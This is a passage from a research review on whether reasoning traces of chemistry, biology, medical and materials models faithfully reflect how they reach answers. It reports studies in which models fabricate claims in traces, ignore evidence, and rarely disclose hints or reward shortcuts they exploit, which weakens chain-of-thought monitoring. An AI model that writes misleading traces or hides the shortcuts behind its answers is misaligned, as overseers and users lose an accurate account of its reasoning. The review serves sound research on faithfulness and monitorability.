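Li and colleagues conclude that a chemical trace is a "hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad". In their view, it explains the answer poorly, but the model keeps structural notes in it and uses them to answer. For claims about functional groups, there is good evidence that the trace is a poor explanation. Traces of correct answers often contain wrong groups, and correct groups have little effect on those answers.

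Chem-R's trace works as a scratchpad in the sense that its notes can affect the answer. Learning to write traces may have created this dependence without making the answers better. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, a version of Chem-R trained only on direct answers wrote molecules about as accurately as the full model. It also came close to the full model at describing molecules, with a BLEU-4 score of 40 against 41, and matched it at 42% on a set of instructions for generating and editing molecules.

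Chem-R's training data may help explain both the useful drafts and the false claims. The teacher model received the correct functional groups and the final answer before it wrote each trace. Wang and colleagues then removed the answer and kept the trace only if the model could produce the answer again from the remaining text. This favours traces that contain enough clues to the answer, in whatever form. The student learned to write in the same confident style, but it must answer new questions without being given the correct groups. The training data can't be the only source of fabrication, because the underlying Llama model invented groups before its chemistry training.

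Including the correct information during training raised accuracy on reaction prediction after distillation from 13% to 69%. Training on traces with many accurate, relevant facts can evidently improve a student model a lot, even if its answers later depend little on its own statements about groups.

Models can do well on some chemistry tasks without writing out their reasoning. On ChemCoTBench, *LatentChem*'s model won 59.88% of non-tied comparisons against a version that wrote out its reasoning. But the content of the latent steps turned out to matter little, so it remains unclear whether either model was reasoning through intermediate steps at all.

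### What ChemCoTBench can show

*Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemCoTBench, which tests chemical reasoning through small operations on molecules, such as adding, deleting or substituting a group. (A different team built the claim checker.) The benchmark's 1,495 questions cover 22 subtasks, which include counting rings, deciding whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule, editing a molecule, improving a property such as solubility, and predicting a reaction.

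The benchmark scores only final outputs, although the "CoT" in its name stands for chain of thought. For example, a model asked to add a hydroxyl group to benzene (`c1ccccc1`) would get full marks for the correct answer, phenol (`Oc1ccccc1`), even if its trace said it added an amine.

The benchmark can therefore show whether a model has the skills that its traces seem to describe. ether0 scored 94% on adding functional groups and 78% on substituting them, but failed the task of counting them. The failure may partly reflect its training, in which every answer was a molecule or a reaction. If a model can't identify groups when asked directly, a chemist has reason to doubt what it writes about them. But a perfect score would not show that the statements in a particular trace were true or that the answer depended on them.

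ChemCoTBench also includes about 22,000 training examples with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Thirteen chemistry doctoral candidates checked the names of groups, molecules, reactions and operations in its annotated traces. They found almost no errors in the simpler tasks and an accuracy of about 90% or more in the optimisation and reaction tasks, and the team corrected the mistakes. The candidates were checking training data, whereas the claim checker is used on the traces models write after training.

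A later version, *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores intermediate steps. It requires the model to fill in a template with entries such as the reaction type and the product, and a program checks each entry. *MolecularIQ* (2026) instead has a language model grade free-form traces on nine aspects of chemical skill. It instructs the grader to judge the reasoning as written, without analysing the problem independently, so the grader may accept a fluent false claim.

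Guo and colleagues asked eight models whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. The models were right 86.9% of the time on average, but only 29.9% of their responses matched the reference at every step, so at least 57% of responses had a correct verdict and a failed step. This fits the finding that right answers often come with false claims, but the test is very strict because it requires the exact string that RDKit would write for each molecule. That string follows a software convention, and a model can recognise that two strings represent the same molecule without being able to produce RDKit's version.

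In a sample of 300 traces, the program's assessments matched those of expert chemists on 87.4% of steps, close to the 90.1% agreement among the chemists. Disagreements clustered in tasks with several reasonable routes to an answer, such as retrosynthesis.

These scores still don't show whether the answer depends on the steps. One smaller experiment comes closer. Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 correct intermediate results without revealing the final answer:

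| Task | Direct question | With template | With template and correct intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same molecule or not, accuracy | 63.7% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Counting rings, average error | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.45 |

The model could use correct intermediate results on the first task, though it may have had little left to do if those results included standardised strings for both molecules. Correct intermediate results made almost no difference on ring counting.

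## Do traces in biology, medicine and materials science reflect the evidence given?

In chemistry, a program can compare what a trace claims about a molecule with the molecule itself. Other sciences allow similar checks, but most of these cover only a small part of the argument:

| Input | What a program can check | What it can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a DNA sequence | which base the trace says has changed | how the change leads to a disease |
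| List of active genes in a cell | whether a named gene is on the list and typical of that cell type | whether that gene decided the answer |
| Medical question or scan | whether the trace mentions a detail that researchers altered | whether the clinical argument is sound |
| X-ray pattern of a crystal | whether the material can produce a peak at the stated angle | whether the rest of the interpretation follows |
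| Record of simulated experiments | what each possible cause predicts | how the model weighed the results |

These checks can show whether the reasoning is sound, but a test of faithfulness still requires changing the input or the trace.

### Answers that hardly depend on the DNA

Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, did this with six models that answer questions about biological data. Three of them also produced explanations that the team could examine:

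- **BioReason** receives a stretch of DNA with and without a mutation and names the disease to which the mutation contributes. A separate network, Evo2, converts the DNA into vectors. The prompt also describes the gene and its biochemical pathway in words.
- **BioReason-Pro** predicts a protein's functions. It receives vectors computed from the protein's sequence, text about its family, and a list of likely functions from another program, GO-GPT.
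- **C2S-Scale** identifies a cell's type from a list of its genes, with the most active first.

The team shuffled one input and left the others unchanged. In a second test, they combined inputs from two genomes, proteins or cells so that the inputs supported different answers. The table includes ChatNT, which receives DNA without any text describing it, as a contrast. BioReason-Pro's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall.

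| Model | Original input | Shuffled input | What the answer followed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | 84.7% | 84.7% | gene and pathway text (97.9%) |
| BioReason-Pro | 0.855 | 0.856 | GO-GPT's suggestions (99.7%) |
| C2S-Scale (27 billion parameters) | 44.6% | 35.1% | gene list, over a description of another cell type (93.7%) |
| ChatNT (finding one type of splice site) | 98.8% | 50.2% | not tested |

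BioReason and BioReason-Pro may have had little need for the sequence. A lookup table that maps each gene's name to its most common disease is right 93.2% of the time on BioReason's test set. Removing the gene's name also lowered BioReason's accuracy more than any other change. GO-GPT bases its suggestions on the protein's sequence, so BioReason-Pro can benefit from the sequence by copying them.

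Fang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors alone to see whether the models were missing useful information. For BioReason, they used 165 questions in which the same text can correspond to different diseases. The classifier reached 73.5%, compared with 70.8% for the best guess from the text, and the improvement came from a single gene. The evidence is stronger for proteins. When proteins from the same family differed in whether they bind DNA, the classifier ranked them correctly much more often than BioReason-Pro did (0.898 against 0.736, where 0.5 is chance).

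### The same mutation in every trace

BioReason's traces begin with the DNA base change and its position in the genome, then give the steps that lead from the gene to a disease. Only the DNA vectors contain the base change. The prompt doesn't give the position, so the model has to recall or invent it.

Fang and colleagues compared the model after SFT with the version that had also been through RL with GRPO. They tested the stated base change on 111 held-out questions in which one base replaces another. (The number of changed answers is the sum of the separate counts they report.)

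| Measure | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease, original DNA | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| Correct disease, shuffled DNA | 81.4% | 84.7% |
| Answers that changed when the DNA was shuffled | 229 of 1,449 (15.8%) | 101 of 1,449 (7.0%) |
| Correct base change in the trace | 3.6% (4 of 111) | 7.2% (8 of 111) |

After RL, the model wrote that a T had become a C in all 145 held-out traces, although some of the mutations were of other kinds, and it wrote the same when the DNA was shuffled. Its eight correct statements are the cases where this happened to be true, so the doubling from 3.6% to 7.2% does not mean that RL taught the model to read DNA. Choosing at random among the twelve possible substitutions would be right 8.3% of the time. The SFT version was also usually wrong, but its statements varied and sometimes changed with the DNA.

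So the trace includes an observation the model did not make. This is good evidence that the first step is unfaithful, although nobody edited the stated base to see whether the predicted disease would change. RL made the final answer more accurate and less sensitive to the DNA, as measured by the number of answers that changed. Across 42 versions of BioReason with different sizes and amounts of training, more accurate versions did not consistently benefit more from the DNA.

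The team also trained BioReason to state the changed bases in place of its usual trace. In the better of two versions, these statements were correct for 67.1% of held-out questions, but for only 12.2% after shuffling. Most of these questions involved DNA that had appeared in training, and the model was right 14.8% of the time on new DNA. Shuffling lowered disease accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the model's answer hardly depended on the DNA even when it stated the mutation correctly.

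### Evidence that the answer leaves out

BioReason-Pro's traces can include evidence that is not reflected in the answer. In 53 of the conflict tests, the family information came from a protein with a certain function, such as binding DNA, while the sequence and GO-GPT's suggestions came from a protein without it. All 53 traces repeated the family information, and 23 described the function in different words, but none of the 53 answers included the function. Following GO-GPT may have been reasonable, but a biologist reading one of those 23 traces would expect the function to appear in the answer.

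C2S-Scale does not normally write a trace, so Fang and colleagues asked it to name a cell type and then list the genes that supported its choice. Because these rationales came after the answer, they could not have influenced it. Each listed about 65 genes, and in every dataset at least 94% of these were in the input. Most were genes for ribosomal proteins, which cells of almost every type need. Only 10.6% were marker genes, which are more active in that cell type than in others, while random picks from the input would have given about 16%. Among the first five genes listed, 21.6% were marker genes.

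The answers, however, depended heavily on marker genes. Removing them from the input cut accuracy from 44.6% to 12.7%, while removing the same number of other, similarly active genes had no effect. The rationales are therefore mostly grounded but poor indicators of what determined the answer. Asking for rationales also lowered accuracy from 45% to 41%.

### Edits to medical questions and traces

Medical studies have tested traces more directly. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used 13 kinds of edit to the question and 17 to the trace. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question. Llama-3.1-8B's trace still discussed the acute form, and its answer stayed the same.

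One study analysed the traces of 11 open models after edits to a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or whether a symptom was present. Based on a search for particular words, the trace did not mention the new detail and the answer did not change in 72.9% of cases. The figure was 74.3% when a language model judged the meaning of the trace instead.

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither found that the correct answer had clearly changed. It is more worrying that so few traces mentioned the new detail, though a good explanation can leave out a patient's age if it doesn't matter.

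Editing the trace tests more directly whether the model's answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues cut off half of the trace, deleted a step, replaced a key word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped neighbouring steps, then let the model continue. Averaged over these edits, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. When they asked nine open models to answer without a trace, the median model did 0.4 points better than with one, and three models did more than 10 points better.

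This suggests that most of these models didn't need their traces to answer multiple-choice questions. However, a neutral sentence should have no effect, and average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. The model could also still see the original question and solve it again. Xu and colleagues call such traces "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, since a decorative trace may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

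*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave them 100 medical exam questions, then deleted from each question the information that supported one reasoning step at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Because the study left the trace itself intact, the result shows which facts the answer needed, but not whether the answer depended on the written step.

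In their other test, a planted hint stated that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option in 74–85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. An explanation in the response may reveal less than the trace behind it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that models often disclose a misleading cue in the trace but rarely in the visible response.

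### A changed finding in a radiology trace

A test on medical images gave a very different result. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) asked the models LLaVA-Med and MedGemma questions about X-rays and other scans. They changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The table covers questions with a fixed set of answers, nearly all yes or no.

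| Where the edited text appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In the position of the model's own trace | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| In the trace position, edits to left or right only | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the trace without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers in the trace position, so most of the effect came from the clinical content. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most of these cases.

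That conclusion goes a little too far. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and MedGemma's 30, so an edited sentence saying that a mass is present comes close to stating the answer. The models also rarely needed the reasoning, since adding the original version to the prompt as evidence changed only 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, compared with showing the image alone. As in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, the fact that a model follows a misleading trace doesn't show that it needs a trace to answer. This distinction also helps reconcile the result with that of Xu and colleagues, whose edits mostly shortened or rearranged the trace and seldom contradicted it.

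The result for left and right is based on only 29 and 38 questions, but it matters because confusing them can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. A doctor might correct "left" to "right" in the model's reasoning and still get an answer that assumes the original side.

### Physical law as the answer key

Materials science comes closest to chemistry in what a program can check. X-rays scattered by a crystal produce peaks at angles that depend on the spacing $d$ between its layers of atoms. Bragg's law gives the relation for X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$:

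$$\lambda = 2d \sin\theta$$

One spacing between atomic planes in silicon is 3.136 ångströms. For X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, Bragg's law gives an angle $\theta$ of 14.2°, and the peak appears at twice that angle, 28.4°. If a model reports a silicon peak at 33°, a program can reject the claim without a human label.

In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) built six checks of this kind and applied them to nine models. Three of the checks compare claims about stability, electrical conductivity and magnetism with values from density functional theory, the method that also supplied Mat-Pref's correct answers.

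| Material examined | The program flags | Claims that passed, by model | Flags that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray pattern | a peak more than 0.5° from any real one | 47–82% | 77% |
| Microscope image | a feature larger than the whole field of view | 67–100% | 89% |
| Raman spectrum (light scattered by vibrating atoms) | a peak where the spectrum has none | 7–83% | 93% |
| Crystal structure or composition | a conflict with the calculated property | 64–74% | 92–95% |

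Overall, the program flagged 22.6% of claims from GPT-5.6-Terra, the lowest rate, and 44.5% from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the highest. The true error rates on these checks are probably somewhat lower, because some flags were false alarms, often for peaks just outside the permitted distance. But a wrong claim can also pass. The microscope check, for example, accepts any size that fits in the image.

The team then told four models which of their claims about X-ray patterns and Raman spectra had failed, and let them revise each claim up to twice. The share that passed rose by 10 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking the models to double-check their work without this feedback had no significant effect, so the gain came from the feedback, not the extra attempts.

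Most of the revised claims were still inaccurate. By a stricter standard (within 0.1° for X-ray peaks), only 29.8% of the final claims about X-ray patterns and 9.9% of those about Raman spectra were correct. Kurban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fell back on values the check would accept. For instance, a silicon peak at 28.8° passes the check but fails the stricter standard. Measuring how much the feedback corrected would also require the accuracy of the same claims before revision.

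This is a narrow test of sound reasoning, because the program could check only one claim in each response in the revision experiment. Nobody changed a claim to see whether a later conclusion depended on it. Kurban and colleagues suggest using such checks as a reward in training, but a model could earn that reward in the same way, by giving wrong values that pass the check.

### Agents that don't mention their evidence

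A scientific agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out an investigation over many steps, so its trace includes the results of its own experiments. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution, and a simulator calculated how the solution would react to each test.

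The team could check the results against correct answers or simulations, but had no such ground truth for the reasoning. To assess the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and link related steps. Experts also labelled 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
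| The agent obtains a result and continues without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis but never tests it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The first figure depends on what the agent wrote. A result that influenced its next action but didn't appear in its reasoning would be labelled as ignored. The figure is therefore evidence of poor written reasoning, but unless the trace is faithful, it doesn't show that the agent disregarded the evidence. The pattern was most common where the agents performed best. It appeared in 82% of traces for set procedures, where the best agents had close to perfect scores on the easier versions, and in 60% of traces for testing hypotheses. In routine work, an agent often has no reason to comment on a result that confirms a step worked.

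Ríos-García and colleagues got better evidence of what limits the agents by starting new runs with the first steps of an earlier successful run, including its tool results. For some set procedures, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When the agents had to test hypotheses or plan a synthesis, they improved only if they received nearly the whole record. The team attributes these limits to the underlying models rather than the software around them. The experiment doesn't show whether the written reasoning mattered, because the agents received experimental results along with it.

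### The right evidence and the wrong cause

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole system in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* to avoid relying on labelled traces. They built networks of 20 invented genes and gave each network a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits of the simulated organism. It then had to name the fault before trying to restore the healthy traits.

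All seven models were better at restoring the traits than at finding the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly named the fault in only 55% of them. An agent can often restore a trait without finding the fault, because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for it.

Because the researchers knew the whole network, they could simulate every possible fault under every available experiment. They found that the experiments could identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms. In 43 organisms, at least one other fault fitted the initial symptoms, but an experiment could distinguish it from the true one. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions on these organisms, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The 91% somewhat overstates how often agents had enough evidence to identify the fault, because one experiment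 did not always rule out every alternative.

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records, with different amounts of help:

| Information given with the record | Correct diagnoses, by model |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults and the results each one predicts | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults | 51–74% |
| Nothing else | 37–77% |

The models could find and interpret the decisive result when told what each fault predicted. Without those predictions, the weakest models did no better than guessing between the two faults. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble working out what each explanation predicts. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have contributed to the poor results, since a typical record contained 22 experiments. It is also unclear why Qwen 3.5 did better with no suggested faults (77%) than with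 two to choose from (53%).

These experiments show where the models' reasoning fails, but they do not test whether the traces describe it faithfully. Agents that both raised and lowered the causal gene's activity identified the gene correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that changed it in only one direction. Testing both directions may make the cause easier to recognise, but an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

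## What does rewarding only the answer do to traces?

A reward that depends only on the answer gives the same score to two models with the same answers, however different their traces are. Li and colleagues state the argument formally. For a question $x$, a model $\pi$ writes a trace $T$ and then an answer $A$, which earns the reward $r(A)$. The expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{T}\sum_{A} \pi(T \mid x)\,\pi(A \mid x, T)\,r(A) = \sum_{A} \pi(A \mid x)\,r(A)$$

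The reward $r(A)$ doesn't depend on the trace, so after summing over all traces, the expected reward depends only on $\pi(A \mid x)$, the model's overall probability of giving each answer. Suppose two models each predict paracetamol correctly 90% of the time. One describes the molecule accurately, and the other falsely claims in every trace that the molecule contains a carboxylic acid. Both have an expected reward of 0.9, so the reward does not favor the first model.

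The argument has a limit, because the probability of an answer is an average over traces. If the answer depends on the trace, better traces raise the expected reward. Suppose a trace that picks the right nitrogen leads to the right product 90% of the time, and a trace that picks the wrong one does so 30% of the time. Raising the share of the first kind from 20% to 80% raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.78. If the model instead reaches the right product 90% of the time after either kind of trace, the expected reward is 0.9 regardless of the share of each.

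The proof by Wen, Liu and colleagues that GRPO favours correct traces rests on the same condition. They expect the gap between the two success rates to widen during training, because sound traces become more reliable and lucky answers after flawed traces become rarer. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it. Rewarding only the answer also favours whatever text helps the model, which may not be the text that informs a reader. Chem-R's answers depend somewhat on its half-finished SMILES drafts and hardly at all on the functional groups it names, so RL should shape the drafts more than the named groups.

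GRPO's drift penalty and its division by length depend on the trace, but neither measures whether its statements are true.

### Invented groups before and after RL

Chem-R's training history fits this argument well. Li and colleagues used their functional-group checker to measure the share of fabricated claims at three stages. It was 34.7% in the original Llama model, 22.1% after SFT on chemistry traces, and 22.6% after RL that rewarded only answers. RL raised accuracy on several tasks, including reaction prediction, but the drop in fabricated claims came entirely from SFT.

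When Chem-R wrote molecules from descriptions, about 43% of its traces without a detected fabrication ended in the right molecule, compared with 37% of those with one. With these rates, the formula from the proof by Wen, Liu and colleagues gives a clean trace an average advantage of about 0.04 and one with a fabrication about −0.08, so GRPO would favour clean traces only slightly. This estimate is rough because it pools different questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. It also uses results from the finished model rather than from the model during training.

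The checker may also have hidden a small improvement. It can count a wrong prediction as support for a claim, so it accepts more false claims from a model that makes more mistakes. RL made Chem-R right more often, which removed some of this false support. The rise from 22.1% to 22.6% is in any case too small to interpret, because it comes from a single training history.

*FaithRL* (2026) reports a similar result outside chemistry. At the start of training, evidence supported 51.4% of the steps in a model's traces, and standard GRPO did not meaningfully increase that share.

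### How ether0's traces deteriorated

ether0's traces got worse during RL while its answers improved. Narayanan and colleagues saw invented chemical names, brackets mixed into the text, reasoning that wandered away from the problem, and characters from other scripts, such as Arabic and Cyrillic.

GPT-4.1 graded the traces as great, alright or bad, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same grades. After the first round of imitation, almost every trace got the top grade. Grades fell during the specialists' RL, most of all for turning systematic names into structures, editing molecules to change their solubility, and retrosynthesis. The solubility specialist trained for only 167 steps, fewer than any other, so grades can fall even in a short run.

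Accuracy rose by a few percentage points when the team left the bad traces out of the data used to merge the specialists. The amount of data can't explain the gain, because the filtered and unfiltered datasets were nearly the same size. A specialist had usually attempted each problem several times, so another of its traces could replace a bad one. The judge graded the final model's traces only marginally better with filtering, but people who read a selection preferred them.

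As a side effect of the judge filtering out traces with Arabic characters, the model began using Cyrillic ones in the final round of RL. The team responded with a pattern search that removed traces containing any of more than two dozen scripts and character sets, including Braille, before the final round.

The switch may have happened by chance. Under GRPO, a stray foreign word can become more common if it happens to appear in correct outputs, and the filter had cleaned the data without changing the reward. Alternatively, the foreign words may have been useful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds more mixing on harder problems and suggests that models mix languages when this helps them reach the answer. For ether0, chance seems more likely because accuracy rose when the team removed traces with foreign words. But the filter also removed other faults, which may explain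 the gain.

These grades measure readability and relevance, not scientific accuracy. A trace with Cyrillic words could still reflect how the model reached its answer. The decline is a problem for a chemist who wants to read the trace, but it isn't direct evidence about faithfulness.

Narayanan and colleagues speculate that traces deteriorate most on the tasks least suited to reasoning models. Two of the three worst cases fit this explanation: writing a trace gave ether0 only a modest benefit on systematic names and no clear benefit on solubility editing. If the answer hardly depends on the trace, rewarding the answer does little to keep the trace from deteriorating.

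### Do models admit to using a hint?

Planted hints test faithfulness more directly, because a researcher knows what changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises that paper's findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Outcome-based RL modestly improved faithfulness before the gains levelled off. When RL led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model disclosed this in its traces less than 2% of the time.

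The early improvement suggests that RL on answers can make traces somewhat more open, which makes sense if the model uses its trace to work with the hint. The result under 2% is more worrying, because in that case the hint was a shortcut to the reward and the model didn't need to write about it.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or more varied open-weight models, with 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. The hints changed the answer to the suggested wrong option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models. The table shows rounded results for seven of the models:

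| Model | Hint acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Hint acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. One new hint, for example, was a direct instruction to use a leaked answer. Changing the test can therefore affect the rate as much as changing the model, and the higher figures aren't evidence that training has improved since 2025.

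They also can't isolate the effect of RL. Young concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgement better than size does. But all 12 models had some form of RL training, and acknowledgement rates among those whose training Young lists simply as RL range from about 40% to 90%. A fair comparison would test one model before and after RL. The closest comparison in Young's review is a study by Feng and colleagues, which found reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. But that study used only one kind of hint, and a model that writes more has more chances to mention the hint.

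Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final responses did, so a user who sees only the response would usually not see the hint mentioned.

In mathematics, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that whether models acknowledge a hint also depends on its form. When a correct hint came as an equation, which a model has to work through, models acknowledged it more than 80% of the time. When it was just the answer, which a model can copy without comment, they often acknowledged it less than 10% of the time, even though it made them more accurate.

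### Right answers that ignore the evidence

Training can also weaken a model's use of the evidence in the question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied this in on-policy distillation, a method between ordinary distillation and RL. The student writes its own outputs, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. (This is a different team from the one that edited medical questions.)

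They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers. For testing, they changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer, and updated every mention that depended on it. They call it evidence bypass when a model that was right about the original paper gives the same answer for the altered one. These are the results on QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing:

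| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| SFT on teacher traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

Each method that improved the answers also made the student rely less on the paper. When the team deleted the necessary evidence, the student correctly declined to answer in 22.0% of cases before on-policy distillation and 14.4% after. Accuracy on papers that the team had only reworded rose almost as much as on the originals, so editing the papers was not in itself the problem. A second dataset, PeerQA, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

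The effect was strongest where the student model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. On-policy distillation increased bypass by about 20 percentage points in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and by about 5 points in the quarter where it was weakest. Xu and colleagues point out that a student model that follows the paper and one that ignores it can behave identically on ordinary training questions, because each question comes with only one paper. The argument about traces is similar, but it concerns the text before the answer rather than the answer's source.

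Distillation need not cause this loss. When only the teacher received the passage that determines the answer, the student's accuracy on original papers rose to 60.6% and bypass fell to 14.8%, below its level before training.

None of these methods used an answer-only reward, so the experiment can't show what RL would have done. BioReason, however, changed in a similar way during RL, as its answers became more accurate and less sensitive to the DNA. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often fell during RL in models that read images as well as text, even on unaltered questions. Jia and colleagues likewise found that standard RL can raise the reward while traces under-report the shortcuts behind it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that a reward that favours something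 other than the stated task can make traces unreliable for detecting misbehaviour.

### When the answer needs the trace

Whether RL improves a trace seems to depend mainly on whether the model needs the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only RL on 40 tasks, such as geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, and measured two things before and after training.

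The first, causal importance, cuts the trace after each token and asks how likely the model is to give its final answer at that point. If that probability is $p_k$ after $k$ tokens and $p_n$ after the whole trace of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_n)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A model that is 90% sure of its answer from the first token scores 0. One that gives the answer a probability of 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on scores about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

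The second measurement is sufficiency. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace, then test whether another language model gives the same answer from the trace alone as it does from the trace and the question together.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the trace. On a task that required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate, but its traces shrank to vague plans that never showed the intermediate grids. On geometry problems, RL led the model to write out slopes, line equations and points of intersection, and both causal importance and sufficiency rose.

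The team trained the model again with RL but made it answer immediately, to test whether the low-scoring traces had been useful. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model was about five percentage points more accurate on average when trained to answer immediately. On tasks where either score was high, it was 18 points more accurate when trained with a trace. This supports the view that RL leaves traces with low scores when the model can do without them.

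Sufficiency usually rose when accuracy improved by more than 50 points, but fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. Accuracy was only weakly linked to causal importance. Most of the gains reported for chemistry models are well below 50 points, though a threshold found on puzzles may not apply to chemistry. A good explanation of a reaction may also score low on sufficiency because it leaves out the full SMILES strings that another model would need.

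The starting traces mattered too. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had collapsed and first trained the model to imitate a few traces from o3-mini, without the answers. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 after RL, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. This supports the usual practice of distillation before RL, provided that the teacher's traces show steps the student can use. Traces written to explain a known product, like those from Kimi K3, may not show such steps.

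Other studies of tasks that require intermediate steps also find that RL can improve traces. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that RL generally reduced errors in derivations, copying and arithmetic more than SFT on reasoning traces did. In mathematics, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni and Kalwar, 2025) found fewer errors within traces after RL, with the largest gains on problems that the model had newly learned to solve. The paper cautions that neighboring steps can be consistent with each other without forming a valid solution.

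*Correlation or Causation* (2025) goes further, concluding that RL made the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model more consistent with a proper causal structure. Yu and colleagues used a model of the same size and family, so the results probably differ because of the tasks and measures. *Correlation or Causation* tested arithmetic, mathematics and formal logic, where the steps are hard to skip.

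Even in mathematics, rewarding only the answer improves reasoning unevenly. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct answers improved early in training on problems the model could learn from, but stayed poor on many others. On those, the model sometimes began well, made a serious mistake and still received the full reward because its final answer was right.

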